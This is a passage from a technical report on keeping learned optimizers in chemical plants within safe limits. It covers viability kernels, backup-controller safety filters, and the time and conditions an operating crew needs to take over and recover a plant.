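The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of states. With 128 divisions per state, a model with two states has about 16,000 cells, one with four has 268 million, and one with six has more than four trillion. A distillation column usually needs at least one state for every tray, so a full grid is infeasible for even a modest column.

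Tabbara and colleagues tested their method on a laptop with 18 GB of memory, using an oscillator and several vehicle models. For models with two to four state variables, the program classified between 88 and 98% of the state space in about 5 to 32 minutes. With five state variables, it ran out of memory after eight rounds of splitting, having classified only 11.5%.

To avoid a grid, one can describe the safe set by a simple shape. An ellipsoid needs only a center and a matrix. A polytope, a region with flat faces, can fit the true set more closely but may need many faces or corners. A zonotope is a symmetrical polytope built from a center and a list of directions. It suits linear models because a linear step turns one zonotope into another. Mitchell and colleagues choose how far the zonotope extends in each direction by solving an optimization problem that computers handle efficiently. The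 resulting set lies inside the true kernel for a finite period, so it errs on the safe side for that period. In a quadrotor model with six state variables, they found a larger invariant set than earlier work with ellipsoids had.

For linear models, Wetzlinger and Althoff can compute backward reachable sets with well over a hundred state variables, because the computation grows only polynomially with the number of states. That would cover many process units. But results for reachable sets don't carry over directly to kernels. In principle, one can find the kernel by removing from $X$ the states that cannot avoid failure. As Mitchell and colleagues note, though, the shapes used to represent reachable sets are usually convex (without dents or holes), and what remains outside a convex set is not convex, so those shapes cannot represent it.

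One can also train a neural network to approximate the value function of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. This can handle more states but loses the safety guarantees, as Wetzlinger and Althoff observe. Tonkens and colleagues show learned functions that mark part of the unsafe region as safe. They repair these functions by recalculating values only near the supposed boundary of the safe region, where mistakes matter most, and spreading to neighboring cells until the values stop changing. This was 10 to 100 times as fast as recalculating everything, but it still needs a grid, and the proof holds only for the grid version of the problem.

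Chemical engineers have developed their own method. In *Computing control invariant sets of nonlinear systems*, Decardi-Nelson and Liu (2022) treat the cells as points in a network and draw an arrow from one cell to another if some permitted input could take the plant between them. If the arrows from a cell lead around a loop, or into one, then according to the network the plant can stay within limits forever from that cell. The program discards all other cells. Like the third calculation in the table, it keeps a cell if any state in it might remain within limits, so the result contains the true kernel and usually some states outside it. This excess disappears as the cells shrink. Their earlier paper, *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020), covers disturbances and offers a version that errs on the safe side.

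The standard form of this algorithm becomes impractical above four states. For units in series, where each affects only the next, Decardi-Nelson and Liu divide the plant into overlapping pieces. The result for each piece depends on what is assumed about the unit upstream. In a small example with two states, treating the upstream state as something the controller could choose made the safe set too large, while treating it as a worst-case disturbance left the downstream piece with no safe states. Their algorithm allows for both possibilities, then checks the doubtful cells against the full model. This took about four hours on a server for three stirred reactors in series, with six states in total. That is an improvement, but the test used an idealized model of the reactors at constant temperature, with one adjustable input and no disturbances.

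A full kernel for an entire refinery unit is therefore well beyond these examples. It is more realistic to build a small model of one hazard, such as loss of cooling in a reactor, and represent the rest of the plant as bounded disturbances. Decardi-Nelson's thesis, *Graph-based Computation of Control Invariant Sets*, uses such sets in economic model predictive control, where the controller should keep the plant in a chosen zone. The controller may not be able to keep the plant in all of that zone, so the thesis replaces the zone with a subset in which it can. The box of limits given to a plant's learned optimizer could be trimmed in the same way.

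### When the model is wrong

A mathematically sound calculation can still be wrong about the real plant, because the plant will differ from the model. The upper edge for the reactor is the maximum cooling minus the maximum disturbance, divided by the self-heating rate. If deposits in the cooling jacket reduce the maximum cooling from 2 to 1.8 K/min, the edge falls from 15 to 13 K. If the self-heating rate is also 0.12 instead of 0.1 per minute, the edge falls to 10.8 K. An optimizer that keeps to 14 K would then be operating where a controller could lose control of the reactor, even though 14 K is within the calculated edge of 15 K.

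Whether the model is linear also matters, because reaction rates rise faster than in proportion to temperature, and a linear model fitted near normal operation does not capture this. Suppose the true self-heating is $1.44\,(2^{x/10} - 1)$ K/min. Near $x = 0$ this is very close to $0.1x$, but at 15 K it is 2.6 K/min instead of 1.5, and the upper edge is only 10.3 K. This error is a serious weakness of the linear methods that can handle a hundred states, because a learned optimizer may move the plant well away from the point where engineers fitted the model.

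The usual remedy is to treat model error as an additional disturbance. If the model could be wrong by up to 0.3 K/min, the engineer raises the worst disturbance from 0.5 to 0.8 K/min, and the edge moves from 15 to 12 K. Each further 0.1 K/min of model error lowers the edge by another 1 K, and at an error of 1.5 K/min the kernel shrinks to the single point $x = 0$. The engineer needs an error bound large enough to cover the actual error but small enough to leave a useful region. Plant records can support such a bound where the plant has often run, but they help much less at operating points that only the optimizer has found.

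The calculation also assumes that the controller receives the true state. If the reactor's thermometer may read 1 K low, the controller has to stop at a reading of 14 K to be sure of staying below 15 K. Many plant models also include concentrations that nobody measures continuously. The controller has to rely on estimates of these, and it needs a separate margin for the estimation error.

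## How can a backup controller hold a learned optimizer inside a safe set?

Computing the whole viability kernel is infeasible for most process units. But to judge a single move, it is enough to check that a simple, trusted controller, called the backup controller, could still bring the plant to safety afterwards. A simulation can often check this within one control step. A safety filter runs this check on each action the optimizer proposes, then passes, corrects or replaces the action.

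### One step of the filter

An engineer supplies the filter with a model of the plant, a backup controller $\pi_b$ and a base set $B$, which is a small region where the backup controller can provably hold the plant forever. The base set usually surrounds a steady state. The filter then repeats the same routine at every control step:

1. The optimizer proposes an action $u$.
2. The filter predicts the state to which $u$ would lead.
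3. From that state, it simulates $N$ steps under the backup controller.
4. If the simulated plant stays within limits and ends in $B$, the filter passes $u$.
5. If not, the filter changes $u$ just enough to meet the test, or applies the backup controller's action instead.

In symbols, with $z_j$ for the simulated states, the filter passes $u$ if

$$z_0 = f(x_k,u,d_k), \qquad z_{j+1} = f(z_j,\pi_b(z_j),d_{k+1+j})$$

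$$z_0,\ldots,z_N \in X \quad\text{and}\quad z_N \in B$$

for every sequence of disturbances from $D$. Each successful test also covers the following step. If the optimizer's next proposal fails, the backup controller can act at once, because the filter has already checked its whole route to $B$. The proof therefore involves only the backup controller, and the optimizer can be any neural network at all.

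The one-state reactor from the previous section is an example. Its temperature $x$ must stay below 25 K, extra cooling can reach 2 K/min, and above 15 K even a perfect controller may fail to keep the temperature below 25 K. The backup controller here applies cooling of $0.4x$, up to the maximum. This keeps the temperature below 5 K once it is there, so $B$ runs from 0 to 5 K. If the filter simulates 20 minutes, the backup controller can bring the reactor into $B$ within that time from any temperature up to 13.6 K.

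Now the reactor is at 13 K, and the optimizer proposes only 0.8 K/min of cooling for the next minute. Under the worst disturbance, the temperature would rise to about 14.05 K, and the backup controller would need almost 24 minutes to reach $B$ from there, so the filter rejects the proposal. The filter can instead raise the cooling to 1.2 K/min, about the least that passes, or apply the full 2 K/min.

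At 14.05 K the reactor would still have been inside its kernel, and the optimizer might have held it there safely for months. Backup-based safety filters, however, often judge safety by whether a backup maneuver is feasible, not by whether the main controller could continue operating safely. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) identify this as a key source of the filters' conservatism in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. It is arguably the right test for a plant where the optimizer may fail at any moment, because something other than the optimizer must then be able to keep the plant safe.

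### How simulation enlarges a small set

The base set $B$ alone would restrict the optimizer very tightly. Simulating the backup controller forward adds every state from which that controller reaches $B$ in time. How much this adds depends on the backup controller and the length of the simulation. The table gives the upper edge of the resulting set for the reactor under the worst disturbance.

| Simulated time | Backup can use 2 K/min | Backup can use 1.5 K/min |
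|---|---|---|
| None (base set only) | 5 K | 5 K |
| 10 minutes | 11.3 K | 8.2 K |
| 20 minutes | 13.6 K | 9.3 K |
| 30 minutes | 14.5 K | 9.8 K |
| No time limit | Just under 15 K | Just under 10 K |

A timid backup controller thus costs the optimizer a third of the kernel, however long the simulation runs.

Backup control barrier functions use the same enlarged set but correct the optimizer more gradually. An ordinary control barrier function is a margin $h(x)$ that is positive in the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

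$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

With $h = 15 - x$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ per minute, the reactor may warm by up to 2 K/min at $x = 5$ K, by up to 0.2 K/min at 14 K, and not at all at 15 K. It is hard to find a margin for which some permitted action always satisfies the condition. The obvious choice, $h = 25 - x$, fails because at 24 K it allows a rise of only 0.2 K/min, but under the worst disturbance the reactor warms by 0.9 K/min even with full cooling.

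A backup control barrier function avoids this by taking its margin from the simulation. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, write it as

$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\min_{0\le\tau\le T} h(\phi_b(\tau,x)),\; h_b(\phi_b(T,x))\right\}$$

where $\phi_b(\tau,x)$ is the state after the backup controller has run for a time $\tau$ from $x$, $h$ is the margin to the plant's limits, and $h_b$ is the margin inside the base set. The value is the smallest margin anywhere on the simulated route. As long as it is not negative, some permitted action exists, namely the backup controller's own. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the optimizer's proposal that satisfies the barrier condition at many points along the route.

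### A closed-form filter and larger base sets

That choice takes a good deal of computing. The filter has to work out how a small change now would alter the whole simulated route, so for a model with $n$ states it integrates $n + n^2$ equations at every step, and then it solves an optimization problem with many constraints. Van Wijk and colleagues reduce both tasks by considering only blends of the two controllers' actions:

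$$u = (1-\mu)\,u_{\text{optimizer}} + \mu\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad 0 \le \mu \le 1$$

At each checked point $i$ on the route, the barrier condition becomes $a_i + b_i\mu \ge 0$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ come from the simulation. The smallest safe $\mu$ is the largest value of $-a_i/b_i$ among the points where $b_i$ is positive, or zero if all those values are negative. This formula replaces the optimization, and the filter integrates only $3n$ equations for a system with $n$ states. For a simulated aircraft with eight states, the filter integrated 24 equations instead of 72, and the aircraft stayed inside its permitted airspace.

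Older blending filters increase $\mu$ by a fixed rule as the margin shrinks. In the same simulation, such a filter kept the aircraft inside the boundary but made it roll back and forth because the two controllers counteracted each other. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) nevertheless uses this simpler kind on a real jet, the VISTA F-16, where the main controller may be a person or an AI.

The closed form applies the same value of $\mu$ to every input, which is a drawback for plants. If an optimizer moves ten valves and only one move is dangerous, the filter shifts all ten toward the backup controller's positions and may upset parts of the plant that were running well.

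Another approach is to enlarge the base set before the filter runs. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, August 2026) starts with a small base set and searches for a new controller and a larger set from which that controller can bring the plant into the original set within a fixed time. The larger set must contain the original and lie within the limits, and the controller must stay within its input range. Polynomials describe both the set and the controller, so each requirement becomes a condition that some polynomial is never negative. A computer can prove this by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares.

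The program alternates between improving the controller and improving the set, and it may stop at a local optimum. In tests on a two-state model and a four-state quadrotor model, the larger base set let the main controller run longer before the filter intervened, though only slightly longer for the quadrotor. Chun and colleagues leave higher-dimensional models to future work. Reaction rates are not polynomials in temperature, so an engineer would have to approximate them with polynomials, as Chun and colleagues did with a sine.

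If the model's parameters are wrong, the backup controller may not keep the plant inside the base set. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore includes a proof, for a model of a flying vehicle, that one backup controller holds its base set for every parameter value in a given range. The reactor's base set would pass such a test, because the backup controller still cools the reactor at 5 K with the fouled cooling jacket and faster self-heating of the earlier example. But under those conditions the kernel ends at 10.8 K, while a filter that simulates the clean reactor would still approve states up to 13.6 K. The check for bad parameters therefore has to cover the simulated route as well as the base set.

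### Learning the model

One method from 2026 uses machine learning to supply a good model when the engineer lacks one, and another from the same year uses it to supply a good backup controller. The tests of both methods used simulated vehicles, robots and textbook control tasks, not a plant.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli of Imperial College London start with a backup controller and a base set but no model of the system. They fit a Gaussian process to data collected as the system runs. This is a statistical model that gives each prediction an error range, which is wide where data are scarce. The filter simulates one step under the learned policy and the rest under the backup controller, and the error range grows or shrinks from step to step. This produces a chain of ellipsoids, each meant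 to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The learned policy may act only if all the ellipsoids lie within limits and the last lies inside the base set.

By the end of training, the method broke no limits in any of ten tasks. In seven of them it also earned the highest average reward among the methods that never broke a limit. Two common forms of constrained reinforcement learning, which enforce limits only on average, sometimes earned far more reward but broke limits in most of the tasks.

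The system broke limits early in training, while the model was poorly calibrated, so a plant would need a good model before the filter went live. The guarantee also weakens over time, because the permitted chance of error at each step adds up. With one check a minute and a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 per check, the total exceeds five over a year, which guarantees nothing. Holding the total to 1% a year would take a tolerance of about 2 in 100 million, which means much wider ellipsoids and more interventions.

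The hardest task was a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables. The filter intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot, which earned only the bonus for staying upright. A plant whose filter always overrode its optimizer would likewise be safe but gain nothing from the optimizer. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of its verified set.

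### Learning the backup controller

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, by Yun, Li and Azizan of MIT, addresses that weakness by training the backup controller. The controller receives a reward only for reaching the base set without breaking a limit, and the reward is larger the sooner it arrives. Inside the base set, a conventional linear controller takes over. Only the linear controller needs a proof in advance, because the filter simulates the learned controller afresh at every step and discards any route that fails.

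A second phase trains the main policy with the filter attached as its final layer, so the policy learns which actions will pass the filter. The method needs no grid, so its computation grows only polynomially with the number of states.

One task is to steer a simulated vehicle, described by its lateral position, speed and heading, along a path that swings outside its lane. The learned backup controller enlarged the safe set by over 40% compared with a conventional one, and cut the typical lateral error from 0.97 to 0.53 m. In a separate test with a longer simulated recovery, the learned set covered 98.18% of the grid points that Hamilton-Jacobi analysis found safe. This is close to the best possible, but the test covered only one cross-section of a three-state model.

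In the other task, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables flew a looping maneuver under a ceiling. The share of relevant states from which the backup controller could recover rose from 60% to 84%, and near the ceiling from 35.5% to 69.3%. Neither the vehicle nor the quadrotor broke a limit in 10,000 test runs of each task. Choosing an action took under a millisecond, which is negligible on the timescale of most plants.

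When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained quadrotor policy, no run stayed safe because the policy had learned to rely on the filter. When they trained a policy without the filter and attached it afterwards, every run was safe but tracking was 41 to 45% worse. A plant owner therefore has a reason to train the optimizer and filter together, but must then ensure that nobody can switch off the filter while the optimizer stays on. The proofs apply only to a known model without random disturbances, and Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware.

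### A chemical reactor with a known invariant set

Jinfeng Liu's group at the University of Alberta has applied these ideas to process control, using a control invariant set calculated in advance. Bo, Yin and Liu (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, simulate a 100-liter stirred tank in which a reaction gives off heat. The state is the reactant concentration and the temperature, which must stay between 345 and 355 K. The controller can change only the coolant temperature, between 285 and 315 K.

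The largest invariant set, computed with the graph algorithm of Decardi-Nelson and Liu, spans the whole permitted temperature range but only part of the concentration range. If the reactant concentration in the tank is too high or too low, the temperature will leave its limits whatever the coolant does, even if it is within them now.

Training uses the set in three ways. Every training run starts from a state inside it. The learning software receives a reward of 10,000 for each step that ends inside the set and a penalty of 1,000 for each step that ends outside. After a step outside, the simulation returns to the previous state so that the software can try again, because continuing after the reactor has left the largest invariant set would not help the software learn to stay inside it.

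Bo and colleagues trained 20 policies this way and tested each on 10,000 runs of 200 steps, counting a run as a failure if the reactor left the set.

| Training runs per policy | Average failure rate, trained with the set | Average failure rate, trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.42% | 34.30% |
| 30,000 | 6.55% | 19.83% |
| 50,000 | 4.84% | 14.58% |

With the safe set, 10,000 training runs gave better results than 50,000 without it. But training alone did not make the policies safe. Among the 20 policies trained on 10,000 runs, failure rates ranged from 0.02% to 13.90%, although they differed only by chance.

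During operation, a "safety supervisor" predicts the state that the policy's chosen action would lead to and passes the action if that state is inside the set. Otherwise, it retrains the policy immediately. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it takes a safe action from a table prepared beforehand. With the supervisor on, one of the policies kept the reactor inside the set in all 10,000 runs. Retraining also reduced that policy's failure rate without the supervisor from 7.91% to 0.02%.

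*Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) adds disturbances in the temperature and concentration of the feed. It uses a smaller set that allows for these disturbances, and the supervisor searches for the one most likely to push the reactor out of it. Again, none of 10,000 runs failed. When the supervisor checked only the state predicted without a disturbance, 28 runs failed.

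One such search takes about 0.2 seconds and each retraining attempt about 2 seconds, so only two attempts fit into the 6 seconds between control actions. The proof of safety assumes unlimited attempts, so in practice the guarantee depends on the table, which serves as the backup controller. The simulated reactor also followed the same two equations as the supervisor's model, with disturbances inside the assumed bounds, so the perfect scores confirm the method's logic but do not show how well it would work on a real reactor.

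### Who can use the safe set?

A filter guarantees that its backup controller can always bring the plant into the base set, provided that the model is accurate enough, the disturbances stay within their bounds, and the measurements are right. If the optimizer fails and the backup controller takes over first, the operators then receive a plant that is settling into the base set. The takeover may be easy if engineers have built that set around a steady state the operators know well.

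The guarantee assumes a controller that acts at every sample and makes no reading errors, so it does not extend to a crew that has to take over directly. Suppose the optimizer fails while holding the reactor at 13 K, which the filter has approved, with 1.3 K/min of cooling, and the disturbance then rises to its worst value. The backup controller responds within a minute and cools the reactor. If the backup controller is unavailable, cooling stays at 1.3 K/min and the reactor passes 15 K in less than three and a half minutes. A crew that needs ten minutes to find the cause and open the valve would find the reactor at almost 22 K, and the reactor would trip about four minutes later despite full cooling.

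A direct takeover of this kind is likely when one fault disables both controllers. The optimizer, the filter and the backup controller will often share a thermometer, a network and a cooling valve. If the thermometer reads 3 K low, the filter starts its simulation from the wrong temperature and can approve a state outside the kernel. The backup controller then works from the same false reading. The flow meter at Martinez that misled both the operators and the low-flow trip would have misled a backup controller too. Giving the backup controller its own sensors and hardware would reduce this risk, though it would usually still have to share the valve. Unless the backup controller can keep working through the faults that stop the optimizer, engineers should base the optimizer's limits on what the crew can do.

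## How much time and what conditions does a crew need to recover a plant?

To base an optimizer's limits on what a crew can do, engineers need a way to check whether the crew could recover the plant from a given state. Time is the easiest part to check. Process engineers and nuclear regulators have long compared the time operators need with the time available, and their rules are a good starting point.

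### A budget for the response

A crew's response to a takeover has five parts. Someone notices that something is wrong, works out what it is, decides what to do and does it. Then the plant itself takes time to respond, because valves travel slowly and a vessel of hot liquid doesn't cool at once. The crew succeeds if

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{diagnose}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} + T_{\text{lag}} \;\le\; T_{\text{allowed}}$$

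Engineers measure the time allowed in two ways. The process safety time (PST) runs from the start of an uncorrected failure to the hazardous event, such as a vessel bursting. The maximum allowable response time (MART) runs from the moment a variable reaches its action limit, usually an alarm, to the last point at which a correction can prevent the event. The crew has to finish its response within the MART. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) derive the MART from the dynamics of the process alone, regardless of how well operators are expected to perform.

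Engineers do not always start the clock at the same moment. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote the international standard IEC 61511, which counts the PST from the failure, but their own formula counts it from the alarm:

$$\mathrm{PST} = \frac{PV_{\text{haz}} - PV_{\text{sp}}}{dPV/dt}$$

Here $PV_{\text{haz}}$ is the value of the process variable at which the hazardous event occurs, $PV_{\text{sp}}$ is the alarm setting, and $dPV/dt$ is the variable's rate of change. The same confusion arises in nuclear work. A reviewer of a 2008 draft in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote beside one time limit, "Less than 30 minutes from what?"

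Akintoye and Harrow applied their formula to a column that separates xylenes, then refined the results with a dynamic simulation. In one case, the liquid level at the bottom of the column falls from 20%, where the alarm is set, to 5%, where vapor would break through. An optimizer can change how fast the level falls without changing the alarm setting. If it has raised the flows so that the level would fall a quarter faster, the crew has a fifth less time.

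Some equipment leaves far too little time for any crew to respond. In an example from Chevron in Thailand, Soponpalarom (2026), in *Process Safety Time (PST)*, reports that the PST for high pressure in a gas inlet separator was 5.5 seconds by a simple calculation and 15.3 seconds by dynamic simulation. Even an automatic trip might be too slow for that separator, since PTQ (2025) estimates in a refinery example that a trip takes 15 to 60 seconds to respond. Soponpalarom reports several cases in which the PST was shorter than the safeguard's response time, and warns that gradual changes in operation can invalidate the original design assumptions. This warning applies to learned optimizers because they make such changes by design.

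The one-state reactor from the previous two sections gives a simple example of a time budget. The reactor trips at 25 K, and under the worst disturbance, full cooling can save it only if applied below 15 K. Suppose the optimizer fails and leaves the cooling at the value that had held the temperature steady, just as the disturbance jumps to its worst. An alarm reports the failure immediately. The PST runs until the reactor reaches 25 K, and the MART ends at 15 K because the crew cannot prevent a trip after that, and a forced trip does not count as recovery.

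| Temperature at takeover | MART (to 15 K) | PST (to 25 K) | Half the PST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 K | 11.0 min | 16.1 min | 8.0 min |
| 8 K | 8.8 min | 14.8 min | 7.4 min |
| 13 K | 3.4 min | 12.2 min | 6.1 min |

Bridges and colleagues allow a crew 5 minutes to diagnose the problem and decide what to do if the cue is unambiguous and the process simple, and 10 minutes if the process is complex. Both figures assume a staffed control room and a troubleshooting guide. The other times below are invented.

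| Step | Simple process | Complex process |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Diagnosis and decision | 5 min | 10 min |
| Action (opening the cooling valve) | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Lag before the cooling takes effect | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Total | 6.5 min | 11.5 min |

At 8 K, a crew with the simple diagnosis has a little over two minutes to spare. A crew with the complex diagnosis would be too late even at 5 K. At 13 K, the trip comes 12 minutes after the optimizer fails, but the crew can prevent it only during the first 3.4 minutes.

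### When can a company count on an operator's response?

Process companies often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a hazard has enough safeguards. Analysts list the independent safeguards and multiply their probabilities of failure. An operator's response to an alarm can count as one of these safeguards, normally with a failure probability of 0.1.

Bridges and colleagues usually want the maximum allowable response time (MART) to be at most half the process safety time (PST). They also want it to exceed 5 minutes if operators can do everything from the control room, and 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant. Operators must detect the problem, decide what to do and do it within the MART. Bridges and colleagues do not accept expert judgment alone for the failure probability if the crew has less than 15 minutes, several people must act, there are no explicit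 instructions, or the response gives no sign of whether it is working. In any of these cases, the site has to calculate the probability or measure it in drills.

The half-PST rule is best read as a cap on the time an engineer may count on, and the engineer still has to find the point of no return. For the reactor at 13 K, half the PST is 6.1 minutes, almost twice as long as the crew has, because the reactor heats itself. The safe choice is the smaller of half the PST and the time to the point of no return, which at 8 K is 7.4 minutes. The crew with the simple diagnosis can still finish in that time, with less than a minute to spare.

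Bridges and colleagues are consultants at the Process Improvement Institute, which has its own copyrighted method for validating such responses, so the sources of their rules matter. They take the general conditions (independence, the ability to prevent the event, regular testing and audits) from the 2015 guidelines of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. For the limits of 5 and 10 minutes, they cite their own company's database, though they say the guidelines contain similar data sheets. Much of their advice on validation was in a draft of the guidelines but was left out of the published book. The time limits are therefore better treated as experienced consultants' rules of thumb than as an industry standard. The factor of one half has a firmer basis for instruments. According to *Time to Consequence Simulation in LNG Facility*, an automatic safety system should be able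 to finish within half its allocated PST under the US version of IEC 61511, because estimates of the PST are uncertain.

EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from an association of engineering equipment users, is much stricter. Akintoye and Harrow cite its recommended minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. The times in their simulated cases were well below that, so they concluded that the alarms could not count as safety layers. An alarm that allows 12 minutes could pass the consultants' test without meeting this minimum. The longer time is easier to defend for an unfamiliar state. Bridges and colleagues themselves quote nuclear estimates from 1983 that give control-room staff a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and a 99% chance within 40.

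In Britain, the rules depend on how much risk reduction a company claims for an operator's response to an alarm. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets the threshold at a risk reduction factor of 10, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.1. Up to that factor, the alarm needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary one. Above it, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together count as a safety instrumented system, and the British version of IEC 61511 applies. A company that expected its crews to recover the plant in 99 takeovers out of 100, and relied on this to prevent a major accident, would be claiming a factor of 100, so it would have to manage the crew's response as part of a safety instrumented system.

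### Feasible and reliable actions

Nuclear regulators distinguish between whether an operator action is feasible and whether it is reliable, while the process industry's single figure tends to combine the two. After a fire, some US nuclear plants rely on operators to leave the control room and work equipment by hand. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) explains how to judge whether they could do so. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high success rate, under somewhat varying conditions. For example, one success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

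To show feasibility, the plant calculates the time available and compares it with the time a crew takes in a demonstration. To show reliability, it must also allow for what the demonstration leaves out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, stress, or a slower crew. In 2004, an expert panel suggested a factor of two, so an action that took 10 minutes in the demonstration would need 20 minutes available. The NRC was considering a formal rule at the time but later abandoned it. NUREG-1852 includes the panel's work as an illustration but does not require the factor of two.

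With that margin, the reactor crew would need 13 minutes, more than it has at 8 K or even at 5 K. On these figures, its response is feasible at both temperatures, but an engineer would have to justify a smaller margin before calling it reliable. The panel was considering fires, and some of its reasons, such as smoke and protective masks, would rarely apply in a control room, but differences between crews and unexpected equipment trouble apply to any takeover. The NRC also warns that this pass-or-fail analysis may not be possible when only tens of minutes are available and the actions are complex.

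The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), also known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, gives the minimum time intervals that a reactor's design must provide before its safety analysis can count on an operator to act. If the design provides less time, the action has to be automatic. The intervals are not meant for setting times in procedures or training, or for deciding how many operators a plant needs. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), covers how to identify, calculate, validate and keep track of the time limits on manual actions.

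A designer could apply the same logic to an optimizer by requiring an automatic backup for every state in which the crew would have less than a set minimum time to act. But the 1994 criteria apply to events in which the reactor has already tripped automatically, whereas operators taking over from an optimizer may find the plant still running at full production.

### What is missing in a takeover

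All these rules were written for planned responses. Engineers know which alarm will sound, so they can calculate how fast the variable will move and write down what to do, and the crew can practice it. The alarm shortens detection, the written response shortens diagnosis and decision, and practice makes the action quicker and mistakes rarer. HSE's *Control systems*, citing EEMUA 191, says the written response to a safety-related alarm should be "simple, obvious and invariant" and the operator should be trained in it. Logerot's *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* adds that the usual 90% success rate also depends on a working instrument and an alarm that nobody has suppressed. If two people must both respond correctly, and each does so 90% of the time independently of the other, the pair succeeds only 81% of the time.

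An "optimizer stopped" alarm signals that the crew must take over but doesn't identify what is wrong. The right response depends on where the optimizer left the plant, and several variables may be off target at once. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents on a simulated plant with 22 alarms, describes how a single equipment fault can set off several alarms while the automatic controllers are already at the end of their range. The operator then has to find the condition behind the alarms rather than treat each one as a separate problem. Bridges and colleagues give no credit in LOPA for a response that requires diagnosing a novel fault.

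Their method for estimating an operator's failure probability shows how much the preparation matters. It multiplies a lowest error rate of 0.0008 by a practice factor, which for rarely used responses is about $(250/n)^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the number of times a year that an operator practices or carries out the response. With one practice a year, the result is 0.022. For a response that nobody has ever practiced, $n$ is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. Further multipliers allow for poor conditions. High stress doubles the 0.022, and the slight fatigue that they consider normal in the industry doubles it again, to 0.09, just inside the usual 0.1. If the procedure also lacks the necessary steps, a multiplier of 8 raises the estimate to 0.7. The multipliers rest partly on the consultants' own data and judgment, so 0.7 is a rough estimate, but it is far too high for anyone to rely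 on such a response.

A crew doesn't need to diagnose anything if it can shut the plant down, provided that shutdown is safe from every state the optimizer might choose and cheap enough that operators won't hesitate. The crew at Martinez had the option to shut down, but their instructions were to troubleshoot. Where shutdown doesn't meet those conditions, the crew can still avoid diagnosis if the optimizer stays in a region where one written response works from every state. The crew could then practice that response without knowing what state the plant will be in when they take over.

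Regulators have been reluctant to count on improvised responses. When the NRC was preparing guidance on manual action as a backup for digital safety systems, a commenter asked it to credit actions outside the emergency operating procedures and outside the main control room, but NRC staff declined in 2014.

### Criteria for a recoverable state

An engineer can turn all this into a definition to test. A state is recoverable if, for every credible way the optimizer could fail and every disturbance the plant should withstand, the smallest crew allowed on shift can follow a written, practiced response to a known resting state before the MART runs out. The time budget covers only part of this. Five further conditions need their own checks:

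1. The crew can see the state. The NRC asks for indications that let operators choose the right action, carry it out and confirm that it worked. The instruments must keep working when the optimizer stops. If the optimizer has been estimating a composition between laboratory samples, for instance, that estimate may disappear at the moment of takeover.

2. The response needs few simultaneous moves. An operator should be able to make one move, check the result and make the next, while the plant stays within its limits. Engineers can simulate the response with a pause after each move. The pauses should be generous because, as *LOPA and Human Factors 2010* points out, operators are almost always busy with other tasks when an alarm sounds. A state that needs two valves to move at once, as the software at Yokkaichi can move them, could fail this check.

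3. The plant tolerates one wrong move. According to the NRC, the time available should not be so short that people cannot recover from an initial slip. In the reactor, suppose the operator first opens a valve that has no effect, and needs three minutes to notice. At 8 K, the crew has only 2.3 minutes to spare and loses the reactor. At 5 K, it has 4.5 minutes and can still save it. A move in the wrong direction would cost more time, so engineers should simulate the likeliest mistakes and not just a delay.

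4. The response ends in a resting state that the crew knows. This can be a steady operating point that the crew has run by hand, or a shutdown with a written procedure. The plant must be able to stay there long enough for people to find out what went wrong. The standby mode at Torrance would have failed this check, because the refinery had no established operating limits or shutdown criteria for it.

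5. There are enough people at night. The NRC expects every shift to have enough trained staff for the manual actions, and does not let a plant count someone who would be fighting the fire at the same time. For a process plant, the check should use the smallest permitted crew and include the walk to any hand valve. If the response needs two people in the field and only one is on shift, the state is not recoverable on that shift.

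A new operating point can make a plant fail these checks even if its equipment hasn't changed, because it can shorten the MART or add an action that operators must take. In nuclear plants, NRC reviewers examine a modification if it could matter for safety and affects operators' tasks or the sequence, timing or workload of their actions. A similar test for optimizers would have to cover new operating points as well as new equipment.

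If the response takes longer than the MART, Bridges and colleagues suggest redesigning the response or the system, or adding instruments that act faster. A plant with a learned optimizer can also bar the optimizer from entering that state. Lowering the reactor's limit from 13 to 5 K would give the crew 11 minutes instead of 3.4 with no new equipment, but the plant would lose whatever profit the optimizer had found at the higher temperatures.

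## How can an operator's delays and limited actions be put into the calculation?

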